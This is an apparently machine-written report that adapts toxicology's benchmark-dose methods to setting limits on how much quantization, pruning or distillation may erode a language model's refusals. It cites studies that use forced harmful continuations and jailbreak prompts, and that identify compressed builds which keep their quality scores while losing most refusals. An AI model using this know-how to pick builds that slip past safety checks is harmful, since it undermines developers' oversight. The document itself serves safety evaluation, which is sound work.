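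Suppose healthy rats' livers weigh 10 g on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 g. EFSA's default allows a change of 5% of the mean, or 0.5 g, while EPA's allows a change of one standard deviation, or 1.5 g. If the standard deviation were 0.2 g, EPA's default would be stricter because it would allow a change of only 0.2 g. EPA objects to a fixed percentage because the same percentage can be trivial for one measurement and extreme for another.

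EPA acknowledges that its rule also has a drawback, because measurement error inflates the standard deviation and so raises the BMD. If testers scored the harmfulness of compressed models' answers from 1 to 10 instead of counting refusals, a less consistent judge would produce a larger standard deviation, and the compression limit would allow more harm.

### Does Bayesian averaging work better?

*A new bayesian framework for dose-response modelling and benchmark dose determination* (Aerts, Kremer and colleagues, 2026) compared EFSA's Bayesian software with PROAST, the conventional program it replaced. PROAST also averages several curves, but finds its interval by bootstrapping. It simulates many new datasets from the fitted curves, refits the curves to each dataset and takes percentiles of the resulting BMDs.

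EFSA lists four warning signs that a BMDL may be unsuitable as a reference point, and the simulations used the last three to compare the programs:

- no curve fits well enough;
- the BMD is more than 20 times the BMDL;
- the BMD is less than a tenth of the lowest dose tested, not counting zero;
- the BMDU is more than 50 times the BMDL.

The worked example passes easily, with a BMDU only 1.9 times the BMDL. The last cut-off would be useless for a dose measured in bits per weight, because such a dose spans only a factor of eight.

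Aerts and colleagues ran three sets of simulations, each with 1,000 datasets generated from a known curve, so they could check how often the BMDL was below the true BMD against a target of 95%. All three sets used continuous data and a benchmark response of 5%.

| Simulation | BMDL below true BMD (Bayesian) | BMDL below true BMD (PROAST) | BMDU/BMDL under 50 (Bayesian) | BMDU/BMDL under 50 (PROAST) |
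|---|---|---|---|---|
| Based on a study of bisphenol A | 90% | 96% | 83% | 3% |
| Poorly placed doses | 100% | 100% | 99% | 0% |
| Very steep start to the curve | 77% | 73% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

In the bisphenol A simulation, PROAST met the 95% target only because its BMDLs were often extremely low. Its BMDU was typically 267 times its BMDL, compared with 10 times for the Bayesian software. The Bayesian intervals were far more useful but missed the target by 5 percentage points. Both results exclude the roughly one-third of datasets that showed no clear effect of dose.

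In the second simulation, the lowest dose above zero was more than 20 times the true BMD, so the data provided little information about responses near the BMD. In 69% of runs, PROAST's BMDL fell to the lowest value the program allows. Priors kept the Bayesian estimates in a plausible range.

These results favour EFSA's software, but the difference is not necessarily all due to Bayesian statistics. A single setting explains much of PROAST's poor performance on the real bisphenol A data. PROAST requires a decreasing measurement to fall eventually to 77% of its background level or lower, but in those data the measurement levelled off at about 90%. When Aerts and colleagues removed that requirement and reanalysed the data, PROAST's interval narrowed from 0.9–333 to 2.5–37. The Bayesian interval was 6.3–148, which is wider in relative terms. Two of the four authors work for EFSA, which adopted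 the Bayesian software in 2022.

The case for the Bayesian method is stronger in small studies. In a real study with four doses and eight litters at each, the numbers of affected litters were 6, 5, 8 and 8. The Bayesian interval was 0.18 to 1.43 mg per kg, and PROAST's was 0.00002 to 0.62 mg per kg. PROAST's BMDL also varied from almost zero to more than 0.25 mg per kg as the number of simulated datasets changed. With so few litters, bootstrapping can produce only a limited number of different datasets, so its percentiles are unreliable.

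Priors can also include information from earlier studies. Aerts and colleagues built a prior from four studies of chemicals thought to cause harm in the same way, then used it to analyse a fifth study. The ratio of BMDU to BMDL fell from 69 to 13, while the BMD changed only from 0.0098 to 0.0074. A developer could similarly build a prior from results on earlier language models, but the extra precision would be misleading if the new model behaved differently.

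### Which curves belong in the average?

An average can only be as good as the curves in it. EFSA uses 8 curves for yes-or-no data and 16 combinations of curve and distribution for continuous data. *The use of canonical dose-response models for benchmark dose analysis* (2025), by the toxicologist Wout Slob and colleagues, argues for a smaller set for continuous data. Its "canonical" models must meet five requirements:

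- They predict only positive values.
- Their results do not depend on the unit of measurement.
- They can represent groups, such as males and females, whose curves have the same shape on a log-dose scale but are shifted sideways.
- They allow fair comparisons between effects with different maximum responses.
- The curve, the assumed spread of the data and the benchmark response are consistent with one another.

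The third requirement matters most in practice. If two groups' curves are parallel in this way, a single factor converts a dose for one group into the equivalent dose for the other. Toxicologists rely on this whenever they divide a dose by a factor to protect a more sensitive group. Slob and colleagues conclude that the models recommended by EFSA and EPA only partly meet the requirements, and that some give a different BMD if the unit changes from micrograms to milligrams.

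Members of EFSA's working group replied in December 2025 in *Letter to the Editor* (Cortiñas Abrahantes, Solazzo and colleagues, 2025). They accepted that two of EFSA's models are not perfectly independent of the unit, but argued that the effect is negligible. When they rescaled one dataset by factors from 0.001 to 1,000, the BMDL from one of the two models stayed between 0.017 and 0.020, the same range as in five repeated runs without rescaling.

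They also tested the assumption that measurements within a dose group follow a lognormal distribution, the only distribution the canonical approach allows. Of 3,755 sets of organ weights, 22.6% departed significantly from the lognormal distribution and 27.5% from the normal, when chance alone would produce about 5%, so neither is a safe choice on its own. Cortiñas Abrahantes and colleagues add that their opponents never tested whether a smaller set of models gives better estimates. On this evidence, a broad set of models is the safer default, though the dispute is of little direct relevance to refusal counts, which are yes-or-no data.

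### What the BMDL does not guarantee

Even when every assumption holds, about one BMDL in twenty will be above the true BMD. An organisation that set limits for 20 language models should expect about one of those limits to allow more harm than intended.

Whether the 95% figure holds also depends on the shape of the true curve. In the third simulation by Aerts and colleagues, the true curve was one that both programs included in their averages. Its power was 0.4, which makes the curve infinitely steep at zero dose. EFSA's priors give powers below 1 a low but nonzero probability, and PROAST allows powers down to 0.2. Nearly all the intervals were narrow enough to pass EFSA's check, but about a quarter of the BMDLs were too high, so a narrow interval can still be inaccurate.

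The BMDL covers only the random error in a single study. EPA notes that confidence limits do not account for differences between the study animals and the people to be protected. For compression, the bound would not cover other kinds of harmful prompt, language models or quantization methods. It also would not correct for a judge that consistently mislabels harmful answers as refusals, and testing more prompts would only bring the bound closer to a biased estimate.

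The standard calculation also assumes that every observation is independent. Animals from the same litter tend to respond alike, so the EPA recommends methods that account for this. Results from related prompts can also be correlated, for example when a tester puts 50 requests into the same jailbreak template. Treating those results as independent would usually make the confidence interval too narrow.

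Compression studies usually break the assumption in another way, because they send the same prompts to every build. EPA classes this as repeated measures, which also need their own methods. Treating each build's results as a separate sample ignores which prompts flipped between builds, and often makes the interval wider than necessary. A tester should therefore keep the result for every prompt and build, since totals alone are not enough to correct for either problem.

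## What is the dose when a model is compressed?

The calculations in the previous section used doses in milligrams per kilogram, but compression has no agreed unit of dose. A tester could plot refusal against bits per weight, the share of weights pruned, the size of the rounding error, the rise in perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) or the change in the model's outputs.

A limit works only if the dose scale puts builds in the right order and builds at the same dose behave roughly alike. If two builds at 4.5 bits have very different refusal rates, a limit of 4.5 bits will either allow the worse one or exclude the better one.

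The choice of scale matters less when a tester varies only the number of bits, keeping the model and method fixed, because most of these scales then give the same order. The scale still affects the curve between the tested points. Removing one bit roughly doubles the gap between neighbouring values, and with it the typical error. If that error is 1 at 4 bits, it is about 1/2 at 5 bits, 1/16 at 8 bits and 4 at 2 bits. A plot against bits gives each bit equal spacing, while a plot against error size crowds the mildly compressed builds together near zero. Error size also gives the original model a dose of exactly zero, which the formula for extra risk requires.

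### External and internal dose

Toxicologists distinguish the external dose, which is the amount an animal eats, breathes in or absorbs through its skin, from the internal dose, which is the amount that reaches the blood or a particular organ. EFSA's *Scientific Opinion on the application of physiologically based kinetic (PBK) modelling* also defines a biologically effective dose, the concentration available to interact with the cells or molecules where the harm occurs.

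Assessors normally state limits as external doses, although the internal dose causes the effect. *Re‐evaluation of silicon dioxide (E 551) as a food additive*, also from EFSA, explains that they can generally assume the internal dose rises in proportion to the external dose. Silicon dioxide is an exception because its tiny particles can clump together at higher doses, which probably reduces the share the body absorbs.

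The body's limited capacity to remove a chemical can also break the proportion. Slob, Zeilmaker and Hoogenveen (2020), in *The Relationship Between Internal and External Dose*, modelled an animal that receives a constant dose D. Its internal concentration settles at

C = K × D / (M − D)

where M is the fastest rate at which the body can remove the chemical and K is a constant. In one of their examples K is 1 and M is 120, in arbitrary units. A dose of 30 then gives a concentration of 0.33, a dose of 60 gives 1, and a dose of 110 gives 11. The relationship is curved, but a higher dose always produces a higher concentration, so a limit on the external dose can still protect the animal.

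External doses are more of a problem when toxicologists compare different substances, or different forms of one substance. In *Pulmonary response to intratracheal instillation of ultrafine versus fine titanium dioxide*, researchers put two particle sizes of the same white pigment into rats' lungs. Per milligram, the ultrafine form was at least 41 times as potent as the fine form. When the researchers measured dose by the particles' total surface area, the difference was no longer significant. *Translational toxicology in setting occupational exposure limits for dusts and hazard classification* describes a 12-week inhalation study in which the two forms shared one dose-response curve when dose was measured by surface area, but not by mass or volume.

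However, surface area does not make all particles comparable. In *Concepts of Nanoparticle Dose Metric and Response Metric*, Oberdörster, Oberdörster and Oberdörster (2007) defended surface area as a dose metric against a critic who preferred particle number, but they expected titanium dioxide and copper to have separate dose-response curves because their surface chemistry differs.

### Bits per weight and share of weights pruned

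Bits per weight is the compression equivalent of an external dose. It is easy to measure, but in Kadadekar's results it predicts refusal poorly across methods. AWQ and GPTQ, two 4-bit methods that use sample text to guide the rounding, changed refusal by up to 56.8 and 51.4 points, compared with under 3 points for Q4_K_M. Storage size cannot explain the gap, because Q2_K uses far fewer bits and did much less damage than AWQ or GPTQ.

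The same number of bits can also store weights with different accuracy. In *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026) compared two ways of placing the allowed weight values for Llama-3.1-8B. Keeping the model's outputs within a chosen distance of the original's took 5.5 bits per weight when the values spanned the weights' actual range and 7.0 bits when they were centred on zero. They conclude that any fixed bit width is too low for some models and higher than necessary for others.

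The share of weights pruned has the same weakness. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) reports that, at one fixed pruning ratio, Llama-2-7B-chat refused 57% of the time after pruning with a method designed to preserve alignment, 38% after a comparable method without that aim, and 32% after random pruning.

Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, studied stereotyped answers instead of refusal. They asked questions that could not be answered from the accompanying text, so the right answer was that nobody could tell. The original Mistral-7B chose the stereotyped answer 28% of the time. With half its weights removed by Wanda, it did so 52% of the time. With half removed at random, it could barely use language and chose the stereotyped answer about 33% of the time, the rate expected from guessing.

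Within one model and one pruning method, though, the share of weights removed worked well as a dose. Rath and Maliakkal took the questions on which the original Mistral-7B had never given a stereotyped answer. After they used Wanda to prune 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% of the weights, the model gave at least one stereotyped answer on 0.8%, 6.7%, 41.1% and 55.0% of those questions, respectively.

### Does the size of the error determine the effect?

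The size of the error in the weights should be a better measure, since it describes how far compression actually moved the model. The usual formula is

relative error = ‖Ŵ − W‖ / ‖W‖

where W is the original weights, Ŵ is the compressed weights, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. If weights of 0.24 and −0.32 become 0.2 and −0.3, the relative error is 0.045/0.4, or about 0.11.

Theory supports this measure when the outcome is perplexity. *Pushing the Limits of Large Language Model Quantization via the Linearity Theorem* (2024) links the error in each layer to the rise in perplexity. For small errors, the rise is approximately the sum of the layers' squared relative errors, each multiplied by a constant specific to that layer. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) explains that this approximation holds only locally. The approximation also does not directly cover refusal.

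In November 2026, Kaya tested refusal in Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. Every comparison paired a build with its 16-bit original on the same prompts. In the forced test, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens (words or pieces of words) of a compliant answer to each of 562 harmful requests, and the model continued from there. In the free test, the model answered 400 jailbreak prompts without a supplied opening. A larger model judged the answers. Kaya chose the main tests and the rules for interpreting them before collecting the data for those tests.

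The 8-bit builds served as a null comparison, in which no real effect was expected. Their overall rates barely changed, but the judge's label still changed on 3% to 10% of prompts in the forced test. Label changes at that rate are therefore not evidence of harm.

At 4 bits, two models shifted in opposite directions. Qwen2.5-3B continued the forced harmful answers 6.2 points more often than its original, according to the judge. Llama-3.2-3B's compliance with jailbreak prompts fell by 10.3 points (95% interval 6.2 to 14.0). Its refusals of harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks also rose by 5.7 points, so it did not become better at recognising harm. Qwen3-4B showed no significant shift in either test.

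Kaya then checked whether any error of the same size would have the same effect. For both models that shifted, Kaya made six builds with artificial errors. Three used the real rounding errors, shuffled within each group of 64 weights, and three used random noise scaled to the same size. The average shift was +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama-3.2-3B, and both 95% intervals included zero.

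The individual builds varied much more. Llama's six shifts ranged from −7.3 to +6.5 points, though six builds are too few to describe the range well. An arbitrary error of this size can therefore change refusal noticeably, but its size does not determine the direction. Llama's three shuffled builds averaged −4.8 points, almost half the real shift. This suggests that the error values, and not only their arrangement, may matter in that model.

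### What happens when the real error is scaled

Kaya also kept the pattern of the real error and changed only its scale. If E is the rounding error, a scaled build has the weights W + aE. The original has a = 0, the 4-bit build has a = 1, and a = −1 reverses the sign of every error.

| Scale (a) | Qwen2.5-3B: change in harmful continuations | Qwen2.5-3B: likelihood loss | Llama-3.2-3B: change in jailbreak compliance | Llama-3.2-3B: likelihood loss |
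|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −3.0 points | 0.131 | +3.7 points | 0.061 |
| 0.5 | +2.7 | 0.033 | −5.8 | 0.005 |
| 1 | +4.8 | 0.144 | −10.7 | 0.038 |
| 2 | +10.7 | 0.855 | −17.8 | 0.224 |

Likelihood loss measures how much worse the build predicts the original model's replies to harmless prompts. A loss of 0.01 means perplexity is about 1% higher. The shifts at a = 1 differ slightly from those of the actual 4-bit builds because Kaya reconstructed the weights in a 16-bit format.

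The results lie close to a straight line for each model. The slopes are +4.6 points per unit of error for Qwen2.5-3B (95% interval 3.3 to 5.9) and −7.2 for Llama-3.2-3B (−8.8 to −5.6). Each line is based on only a few builds, and neither reversed build differs significantly from its original. But each reversed build differs clearly from the real 4-bit build, so the sign of the error matters.

A standard approximation for small changes would account for this pattern:

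shift ≈ a × (g₁E₁ + g₂E₂ + ...)

Here E₁ is the rounding error in the first weight, and g₁ is the amount by which compliance changes when that weight increases slightly. The sum can be large if many errors change compliance in the same direction. Doubling the errors doubles the sum, and reversing their signs reverses its sign. Shuffling the errors makes the positive and negative terms cancel on average. The sum is only an approximation, and up to a third of Llama's shift does not change sign when the errors do.

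The likelihood loss that perplexity measures grows instead with the square of the error. Training has already brought the weights close to the point where small changes no longer improve prediction, so the corresponding sum is close to zero. Halving the error should therefore halve the shift in refusal but cut the likelihood loss to a quarter. Kaya's half-size Llama build roughly fits this prediction. It complied 5.8 points less often (p = 0.0022), yet its likelihood loss was only 0.005, probably too small to detect with a perplexity check.

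The half-size build is experimental, and nobody would distribute it because it takes up as much memory as the original. But in the forced test of Qwen2.5-3B, real formats also shifted refusal in an order that neither bits nor likelihood predicts.

| Build | Bits per weight | Likelihood loss | Change in harmful continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 8.50 | 0.000 | +0.7 points |
| 4-bit, groups of 32 | 5.00 | 0.108 | +4.1 |
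| Q4_K_M | 5.00 | – | −1.2 |
| Mixed 4-bit and 6-bit | 4.77 | 0.114 | +8.0 |
| 4-bit, groups of 64 | 4.50 | 0.144 | +6.2 |
| AWQ | 4.50 | 0.080 | +4.8 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | 0.265 | −0.7 |

Two builds use 5.00 bits per weight, but only the one with groups of 32 weights sharing a scale shifted. Q4_K_M's interval runs from −4.4 to +2.1 points. Among the builds Kaya included, MXFP4, a 4-bit format with unevenly spaced values, has the fewest bits and the largest likelihood loss, and it did not shift either. Kaya excluded a GPTQ build at 4.50 bits that failed completely, with a likelihood loss of 9.3.

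Kaya's study covers three small models from two developers. Each model gave one answer per prompt, always choosing the most likely next token, and most forced answers reached the 128-token cap. The forced and free tests used different prompts, so the contrast between the two models may partly reflect the prompts. Kaya was the only human labeller. The slope of +4.6 may be too low, since the shift on the human labels was much larger (19.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B). These limits cast more doubt on the size of the shifts than on the finding that equal amounts of compression can have different effects.

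Compression can therefore have a dose-response curve, but each of Kaya's curves describes one pattern of error in one model. In toxicological terms, each pattern behaves like a separate chemical, and bits per weight is closer to a measure of how much chemical is present than of which chemical it is.

### Perplexity and divergence from the original

Perplexity works better for comparing similar builds of one model. In *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026) quantized models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it runs, and tested the models' factual knowledge. In 33 of 34 comparisons between builds of the same model, the build with the larger rise in perplexity also lost more accuracy. At the best settings, perplexity rose by 6–16% while accuracy fell by 10–23%. Perplexity can still serve as a dose scale despite this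 mismatch, because a fitted dose-response curve can be steep.

A dose measure that ranks compressed models in the wrong order is a more serious problem. When Sathyanarayanan and Xu replaced the real compression error in Llama-3.2-3B with random noise of the same size, perplexity stayed the same but the loss of factual accuracy was 3.1 times as large. In *Bits or permutations* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 61.8% with rounded weights but 50.0% with random noise of the same size as the rounding error. In both cases, errors of equal size did different amounts of damage, even to ordinary accuracy.

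Perplexity is an even less reliable measure of dose when comparing different models. When Rath and Maliakkal used Wanda to remove half of each model's weights, Mistral-7B's perplexity rose by 3.5% and its rate of stereotyped answers rose by 83.7%. Gemma-2-9B's perplexity rose by 46.5%, but its rate of stereotyped answers did not change.

Divergence compares the probabilities that the original model and the compressed build give to each possible next token. Helcig and colleagues propose the expected acceptance rate, which adds up the smaller of the two probabilities for each token. For the teacher and student in the earlier distillation example, the overlap is 0.70 + 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.80, so the two models could agree at most 80% of the time. They average this rate over many positions and treat a build that scores 99% as practically indistinguishable from the original. They also found that accuracy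 on standard tests fell roughly linearly as the Kullback–Leibler divergence rose, at least for small changes.

But divergence doesn't distinguish a compressed model that refuses more often from one that refuses less often. If the original has a 50% chance of refusing a request, compressed versions with a 40% and a 60% chance have diverged from it equally. Averaging divergence over ordinary text can also hide a change in the few tokens that determine whether a model refuses. If a compressed model agrees with the original on 99% of tokens and the disagreements are independent, a 50-token reply still has roughly a 40% chance of differing somewhere.

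Divergence is more useful as an upper limit on how much the refusal rate could have changed. If a tester measures divergence on harmful prompts and finds that the probabilities of whole replies have barely changed, the refusal rate cannot have changed much either. If the divergence is large, the refusal rate may or may not have changed, so the tester needs to measure it directly.

### Looking for an internal dose

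Toxicologists prefer internal doses partly because results based on them generalize better. *A toxicokinetic model for thiamethoxam in rats* notes that toxicity often varies far less between species, and between chemicals that act in similar ways, when researchers measure the concentration in tissue instead of the amount given. With an internal measure for refusal, results might likewise vary less between compression methods.

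The most obvious candidate for the dose is the refusal direction, a pattern in a model's internal signals that is stronger when the model is about to refuse. Kaya measured the change along this direction in 15 builds of Qwen2.5-3B and 14 of Llama-3.2-3B, where a weaker signal was expected to mean more compliance. The correlation was −0.44 for Qwen2.5-3B (p = 0.10, not significant) and −0.54 for Llama-3.2-3B (p = 0.047). Several Qwen builds, including MXFP4, had a clearly weaker signal but were no more compliant. The doubled-error Llama build had the largest fall in compliance, but its signal changed in the opposite way to that expected. Kadadekar found that the refusal direction stayed almost unchanged in every AWQ and GPTQ build tested, including those that had lost most of their refusals.

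A different internal measure works fairly well for churn. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) studies reward models, which score answers during alignment training. Each model compares two answers, and the margin m is the difference between their scores. If quantization adds random noise with standard deviation σ to the margin, the chance of a flip is

P(flip) = Φ(−|m| / σ)

A margin equal to σ flips about 16% of the time, and a margin of 2σ about 2%. Across 30 combinations of model and quantization method, 88.9% to 100% of flips had margins below 2σ. For one family of six models, the curves nearly coincided once each was scaled by its own σ, much as the curves for the two forms of titanium dioxide did when dose was measured by surface area.

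The formula did less well for models that judge answers. For a 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B, it predicted that 23.6% of decisions would flip, but 37.6% did. It also doesn't predict whether the overall rate rises or falls, only how many decisions flip. In one reward model, 2.7% of decisions flipped while accuracy fell by 0.3 points. A tester setting a limit on lost refusals would need a measure that also captures the direction of the change, and no such measure has yet worked across methods.

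### Distillation has no natural scale

Quantization and pruning start from the original weights, so a tester can, in principle, reduce the compression until the model is unchanged. Distillation has no such zero dose, because a student as large as its teacher is still a separately trained model and may behave differently.

The student's size is the most natural measure of dose, but other choices can matter as much. *Imprinting* (2026) trained students on correct answers to ordinary reasoning and knowledge questions. The students became more tolerant of risks to people if their teacher tolerated them, and more cautious if their teacher was cautious. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that distillation on harmless tasks made students comply more with harmful requests, and that the size of the increase depended on the prompt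 template, the fixed text placed around each request. Teachers and templates are categories, so they can't be ordered from low to high dose.

Retraining after pruning raises the same difficulty. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026), models from different families refused 66% to 97% of unsafe prompts before whole layers were removed, and 29% to 51% afterward. The researchers then retrained the pruned models to imitate the originals. When the training text included safety examples, the pruned Qwen model again behaved like its original, which refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones. When the researchers used a different selection of text with no safety examples, it refused 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones. Both versions had lost layers in the same way, so they could not be told apart by size alone.

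*Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) uses a continuous scale, how strongly researchers suppress refusal in the teacher. A dose-response curve on that scale could show how much of the damage to the teacher passes to the student, but the dose would be that damage rather than compression.

### Why builds cannot simply be pooled

Toxicologists sometimes set one limit for several chemicals by weighting the amount of each by its toxicity. The German environment ministry's *New evaluation of toxicity equivalents for dioxins and dioxin-like compounds* describes the system for dioxins. Each compound has a factor that expresses its toxicity relative to TCDD, the most toxic dioxin, whose factor is 1. One picogram of TCDD plus 10 picograms of a compound with a factor of 0.1 counts as 2 picograms. EFSA's *Update of the risk assessment of dioxins and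 dioxin-like PCBs* sets a weekly limit of 0.6 picograms per kg of body weight in these units. When EFSA adopted revised factors, its estimates of people's exposure fell by 27–35%.

According to *Relative Effect Potency Estimates of Dioxin-like Activity*, assessors can use this system's factors only for effects that the compounds cause through the same receptor in the body, and only if those effects are additive.

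Compression methods do not appear to meet comparable conditions. If an assessor gave Kaya's default 4-bit format a conversion factor of 1, AWQ's factor would be about 0.8 in the forced test of Qwen2.5-3B, where AWQ produced a shift of +4.8 points and the default produced +6.2. AWQ's factor would be about zero in the free test of Llama-3.2-3B, where AWQ produced +1.0 and the default produced −10.3, so one factor could not serve both models.

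### Could a limit cover one model, method and set of settings?

Kaya's scaled builds allow a rough benchmark dose (BMD) calculation. The original Qwen2.5-3B continued 18.0% of forced answers harmfully, so 10% extra risk means a rise of 8.2 points. With a slope of 4.6, the BMD is 1.8 times the real 4-bit error. The upper end of the slope's interval gives a lower bound of about 1.4, so the 4-bit build, whose dose is 1, would pass. For 5% extra risk, the lower bound is about 0.7 and it would fail. On the human labels it would fail at either level, since 10% extra risk can never be more than 10 points.

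However, nobody can turn a limit of 0.7 into a smaller file. Adding a bit replaces the 4-bit error with a new one rather than shrinking it evenly. In the earlier rounding example, a weight of 0.237 became 0.2, an error of −0.037. With one more bit, the allowed values are 0.05 apart instead of 0.1, and the weight becomes 0.25, an error of +0.013. The error is smaller but has the opposite sign. A curve through 3-bit, 4-bit and 5-bit builds therefore joins different patterns of error, and a straight line for one pattern does not guarantee a smooth curve across them.

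A narrower limit could still be set for one model and one quantization method, with a fixed software version, group size and set of layers to quantize. It would also have to specify the harmful prompts and the decoding method. Bits per weight would then label the steps in a known series, as the share of weights pruned does in Rath and Maliakkal's results for Wanda. A fitted curve could describe that series if the tested builds followed it closely, but any untested step would still need its own check.

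Such a limit would be most useful for compression methods that do not use calibration text. Two people who convert the same model with the same software and settings should then get the same rounded weights, so one team's tests could cover copies made by thousands of others. AWQ and GPTQ are harder to cover because they do use calibration text, and changing it can change the error at the same number of bits. A tester would need to compress the model several times at each level, using different calibration text each time, and treat the differences between the results as part of the uncertainty, much as toxicologists do with differences between litters.

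## Which change in behaviour should the limit hold down?

Researchers who compress a model may measure the response by counting lost refusals, harmful answers, refusals of harmless requests, false answers or stereotyped answers. A compressed model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Toxicologists have the same problem when a study records liver damage, weight loss and tumours in the same rats. They must decide which changes are adverse, and then how large a change to base the limit on. The size of that change is called the benchmark response (BMR).

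A fitted curve cannot determine which effect should set the limit or how much change in that effect is adverse. More and colleagues warn against choosing the critical effect on statistical grounds alone, and EPA's benchmark dose guidance leaves the judgement of how much change is adverse to toxicologists.

### Comparing the possible endpoints

An endpoint is the effect a study measures. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) measured five relevant endpoints in eight models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The table compares 4-bit NF4 builds with their 16-bit originals.

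| Endpoint | Change at 4 bits | Models with a significant change |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests not refused | −1.2 to +18.5 points | 4, all upward |
| Harmful answers | +3.9 points on average | 4, all upward |
| Harmless requests refused | −15.2 to +22.4 points | 4, two in each direction |
| Correct answers on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions | −1.3 to +0.9 points | None |
| Correct answers to ambiguous questions on BBQ, a test of social bias | −0.8 to +2.6 points | 2, one in each direction |

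Refusal loss is the easiest of these to measure, but a model that fails to refuse may still give a harmless answer. Harmful compliance counts only answers that contain harmful content, so it is closer to what a limit is meant to prevent, but labelling it takes more judgement.

Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, matters because a build that refused everything would score perfectly on harmful requests. Kaya's 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B moved somewhat toward refusing everything. Across the eight small models, average over-refusal rose only from 18.6% to 19.1%, but this average hid a rise of 22.4 points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and a fall of 15.2 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Over-refusal should have its own limit, because if a tester combined it with refusal loss in one accuracy score, a gain on harmless requests could offset a loss on dangerous ones.

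The small changes in truthfulness and bias are harder to interpret because they depend on how the tester scores multiple-choice questions. One method shows the model each answer separately and picks the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. Another labels the answers A, B, C and so on, shows them together, and picks the most probable letter. On a test of whether models can tell correct answers from invented ones, the 4-bit build of SmolLM2-1.7B gained 9.8 points under a version of the first method and lost 13.6 under the second.

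On TruthfulQA, the first method found no significant changes and the second found 10 in 32 comparisons. The correct answer always came first in the original list, so a changed preference for the first option would explain most of these changes. Results on the bias test also depend on the method. The uncompressed Llama-3.2-1B correctly answered "unknown" to 0.6% of ambiguous questions under one method and 47.8% under the other.

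These results do not show that compression leaves truthfulness and bias unchanged. Rath and Maliakkal found large increases in stereotyped answers after pruning. But a limit based on either endpoint would have to specify the scoring method, and another reasonable method might give a different limit.

Harmful compliance is therefore the best main endpoint for a safety limit, with refusal loss as a substitute that is easier to measure. The other endpoints still matter. EPA notes that modelling several related effects together usually gives a lower BMDL than modelling any one of them alone, since one animal can suffer any of them. Compression studies measure refusal, truthfulness and bias on different prompts, so they cannot combine the results prompt by prompt. A tester can instead set a separate limit for each endpoint and apply the strictest.

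### Can a quality score stand in for safety?

Developers already run quality tests on compressed models, so a limit based on quality would require little extra work. Kadadekar checked whether such a limit would work by auditing 51 combinations of model and format (45 builds and six baselines), using six models from four families. Kadadekar measured quality with BERTScore (similarity in meaning to a reference answer), ROUGE-L (overlap in wording) and a coherence score.

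Kadadekar labelled a build a "hidden danger" if quality fell by no more than 2 points while refusal fell by at least 10. Nine builds met that definition.

| Model | Build | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
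| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |

Seven of the nine builds used AWQ or GPTQ, and the study included 11 such builds in total. A second judge model relabelled 11,470 answers and agreed with the first on 89.9% of them. All nine builds stayed in the same category under the second judge's labels. The Q3_K_S result is the least certain, because the first judge found a smaller loss at that level.

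Kadadekar also paired each quality measure with each safety measure and calculated their correlation within each model. In all 36 pairings, the correlation was positive for at least one model and negative for at least one other. This is weaker evidence against a link between quality and safety than it sounds, because each correlation rests on only a few builds. If quality and safety did rise and fall together, and small samples showed the correct sign 80% of the time, all six models would agree only about 26% of the time (0.8⁶). The pairings also overlap, so they are not 36 independent results. Kadadekar likewise treats the nine builds as the decisive evidence.

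Those nine builds rule out a limit based on quality alone, because a rule that allowed a 2-point loss of BERTScore would have approved all of them. For Llama 3.2 1B, a benchmark dose for lost quality might not exist, since BERTScore rose in the builds that lost most of their refusals. A quality test can still help reject some builds. It would have caught the AWQ and GPTQ builds of Qwen2.5 1.5B, which lost both quality and safety.

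The audit does not show that any level of compression is safe for every model. None of the six builds at Q5_K_M was a hidden danger, but Kadadekar still calls that level only a "conservative review floor". At Q4_K_M, one of the six builds failed the study's checks. AWQ and GPTQ builds need direct safety tests regardless of their quality. The largest models had about 7 billion parameters, so the audit provides little evidence about whether larger ones would behave the same way.

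Kadadekar found a better warning sign in the wording of refusals, as builds that lost refusals also tended to begin their remaining ones in more varied ways. A score based on this and related changes flagged all nine hidden dangers and one borderline build, and classed 23 of the 45 builds as low risk. However, Kadadekar tuned the score on the same 45 builds. A tester must also run harmful prompts to calculate it, and could count refusals directly from the same answers.

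### Net change, new failures and churn

Two builds can have the same refusal rate but refuse different requests. In the study by Abbas and colleagues, the 4-bit build of Gemma-3-1B failed to refuse harmful prompts more often than the original, with a net change of 6.2 percentage points. The churn, or share of prompts that flipped in either direction, was 17.7%. About 12% of prompts were new failures, which the original had refused and the 4-bit build did not, and about 6% changed the other way.

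The difference can be much larger. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, tested models that choose one answer from a fixed list, for example to decide what a customer wants. They compared a 27-billion-parameter model with its Q4_K_M build on 31,275 questions. Exactly 1,000 answers changed, but the build got only six fewer questions right overall. Of the changed answers, 436 went from right to wrong, 430 from wrong to right, and 134 from one wrong answer to another.

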